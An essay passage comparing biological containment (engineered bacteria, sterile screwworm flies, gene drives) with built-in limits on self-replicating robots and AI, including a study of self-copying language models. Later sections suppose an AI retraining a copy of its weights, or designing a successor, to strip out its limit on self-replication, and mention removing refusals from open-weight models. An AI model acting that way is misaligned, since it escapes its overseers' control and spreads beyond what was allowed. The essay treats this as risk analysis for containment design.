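| *E. coli*, theophylline | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 560,000 cells, or fewer |
| *E. coli*, a natural nutrient used in cell walls | 1 in 110 million cells |
| Yeast, artificial amino acid | Fewer than about 1 in a billion cells |
| *E. coli*, artificial amino acid in essential enzymes | Fewer than 1 in 450 billion cells |

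The rates are only roughly comparable, because the tests lasted for different times and one counted divisions instead of cells. The American standard for engineered microbes is one escape in 100 million, according to *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*. The strain that needed a natural nutrient barely met that standard. When Mandell and colleagues grew it among the remains of dead bacteria, it got the nutrient from them and multiplied without mutating. A low escape rate in the laboratory is therefore little evidence that needing an outside part will contain an organism that can find the part elsewhere.

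Adding a second safeguard does not always help either. If two safeguards each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and they fail independently, both should fail only once in a trillion cases. But when Mandell and colleagues made the strain depend on a second natural nutrient, its escape rate hardly changed. Pairs of redesigned enzymes worked better when each enzyme needed a different mutation to function without the artificial amino acid. Machine designers would similarly gain little from adding a second safeguard that could be defeated with the same stolen key as the first.

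A failure rate that is excellent for robots can be poor for software, because software can copy itself much more often. If one replication in a trillion leads to an escape, a trillion replications have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A bacterium that divides every 55 minutes could have a trillion descendants in about 37 hours if it had enough food. A hundred million robots that each built one copy a year would take 10,000 years to make a trillion copies. A billion copies of a program, each copying itself daily, would take less than three years.

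An escape also matters only if the escapee can compete. The bacteria that escaped from the two-enzyme strain took about six times as long to divide as the contained ones did when given their nutrient. When Mandell and colleagues mixed the escapees with ordinary *E. coli*, the ordinary bacteria took over within eight hours, despite being outnumbered a hundred to one at the start. A robot that escaped its limits might have no such competitors.

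Containment can make an escaped organism harder to control. Changing the genetic code of bacteria to contain them can also protect them from viruses, and *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* warns that this could produce microbes that grow unchecked in nature.

### Sterile insects and gene drives

Sterile-insect programmes release animals that cannot reproduce at all. The best known is the campaign against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle. Since the 1950s, factories have bred the flies in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aircraft. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

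Suppose an area has a million wild males, and the wild population would normally grow fivefold each generation. If the programme releases 9 million sterile males, only a tenth of matings are fertile, and the next generation has 500,000 wild males. With the same release each generation, that number falls to about 130,000, 9,500 and 50 over the next three generations. By 2006 the sterile-male campaign had cleared the screwworm fly from the United States, Mexico and most of Central America. The fly has since spread back through Central America into Mexico, so even a very successful programme may have to continue indefinitely.

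Sterile flies, like NASA's "mule" factory, cannot reproduce. The flies' makers control how many there are, and the released flies die out within weeks if production stops. But releasing infertile robots would not reduce a population of fertile ones, because robots don't need mates.

Gene drives do the opposite of these limits, because scientists design them to spread after release. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. If a share q of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive that does no harm, the share in the next generation is

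1 − (1 − q)²

If the drive started at 1%, it would pass 99% in nine generations. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1%. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London tested a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

Once such a drive was released, its makers could not stop it by closing their laboratory. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has therefore designed "daisy-chain" drives, which depend on a series of genetic elements that disappear one after another over the generations. The design is a biological version of the counter, and mutation could defeat it too, for example by joining the elements so that they spread as one.

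### Whether inherited limits would last in AI

An inherited limit lasts only if each copy receives it intact. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied copying errors in tiny language models that reproduce. Each begins as the text of a program that builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. The text is therefore both run and copied, like the description in von Neumann's constructor. Any mistake the new model makes in writing out the text is a mutation, which its descendants inherit if the program still works.

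Selection made these models copy themselves more accurately. Hintze started with a model that reproduced its text exactly only 5.5% of the time, and let 100 models compete for a fixed amount of computing power. After 16 generations, the rate was 92%, and two mutations that improved the training had spread through the whole population.

In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, and a line of their program added random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of 100 populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because, in each, a two-character change turned the line that altered the weights into a comment, which a computer ignores. Their copies were exact from then on. A model that copies itself exactly has an advantage because it never produces broken offspring.

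Exact copying would preserve a limit along with everything else. Hintze points out that an ordinary copy of a weight file is already exact, so AI that spreads by copying files seems unlikely to lose the limit by accident.

Other results are less reassuring about AI that reproduces with changes. One line of models carried 100 facts that had no effect on which copies survived, and 26 of the facts had mutated after 300 steps. In a line that Hintze selected only for skill at catching falling blocks, even the copying program deteriorated. A limit on reproduction would be more likely to be lost than those facts, because losing it could help a model spread. This is an inference from how other parts of the models changed, since Hintze's experiments did not include such a limit.

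Hintze also tested a real language model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, by training a new model on text that Qwen3-0.6B wrote. After about two days on one data-centre chip, the new model could reproduce the self-copying program almost perfectly. But on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing, and it matched its parent least on text unlike the parent's own writing. The parent's writing would seldom include a refusal to self-replicate unless someone asked for one, so the new model might lose that refusal even though nobody had tried to remove it.

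### Removing a limit on purpose

Low mutation rates protect a machine's built-in limits only against accidental changes. If a limit is deliberately removed, later copies will inherit that change as reliably as they would have inherited the limit.

Suppose a million machines each copy themselves once. At one accidental escape per trillion copies, the chance of any escape is about one in a million. But if one owner in 10,000 tries to remove the limit on copying and one attempt in 100 succeeds, we should expect one success. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who discusses a machine with three independent barriers to reproduction and considers human abuse far more likely to cause trouble than a mutation that happens to get past all three. He adds that a design able to resist a human attacker would probably resist random mutations as well.

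An AI could also remove its own limit. With access to its weights, it could retrain a copy, as people already do to remove refusals from open-weight models. It could also leave the limit out of a successor it was helping to design. Hintze suggests that a model might copy its weights and then train the copy on text it had chosen, but did not test this. Such a model could combine exact copying with deliberate changes, so preventing random mutation would not stop its copies from changing.

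A limit is harder to remove when more of the machine depends on it. Biologists' "kill switches", which make a cell produce a toxin outside the laboratory, tend to fail because a cell can disable the toxin without losing any other function. An AI's instruction not to copy itself is similar, since the rest of the system could work without it. The amino acid in Mandell and colleagues' bacteria is harder to do without because essential enzymes need it to work.

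A robot like Moxie, whose language model ran only in a data centre, has the stronger kind of dependence. A chip with a renewable licence is in between, since it can still run if someone defeats the licence check.

### Why a maker might leave limits out

Makers sometimes have commercial reasons to prevent their products from reproducing without them. The yeast system in *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* would also stop a rival from growing a company's stolen strain. A robot maker could earn more by selling every robot than by selling one that builds the rest.

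Customers may object for the same reason. In the late 1990s, farmers and campaigners attacked "terminator" technology, a genetic method for making crops produce sterile seed, because farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it, even though the sterility would also have helped keep engineered crops from spreading.

Dependence also makes a machine less reliable. A robot that needs instructions sent to it is useless when its connection fails, and an enemy can jam the signal. In Ukraine, jamming has led both armies to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or steer themselves during the final approach. An army that wanted robots to repair and replace each other near the front would have a strong reason to store the instructions in the robots themselves.

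Jacobstein (2006) warns in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that very strict rules could handicap the countries that obey them while others ignore them. He also accepts that a determined and skilled adversary could get around most built-in controls, so he recommends monitoring and defences as well. Freitas and Merkle want governments to ban the dangerous designs and allow the safe ones under supervision. That is more realistic than relying on makers' goodwill, but inspectors would have to tell the designs apart even if two robots differed only in what their memories contained.

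Even a maker who builds in a strong limit usually keeps the means to lift it. The company that runs the transmitter, sells the outside part or holds the signing key can make as many machines as it likes. Its commercial interest is in preventing copies that it isn't paid for, and it can do that without limiting its own ability to make more.
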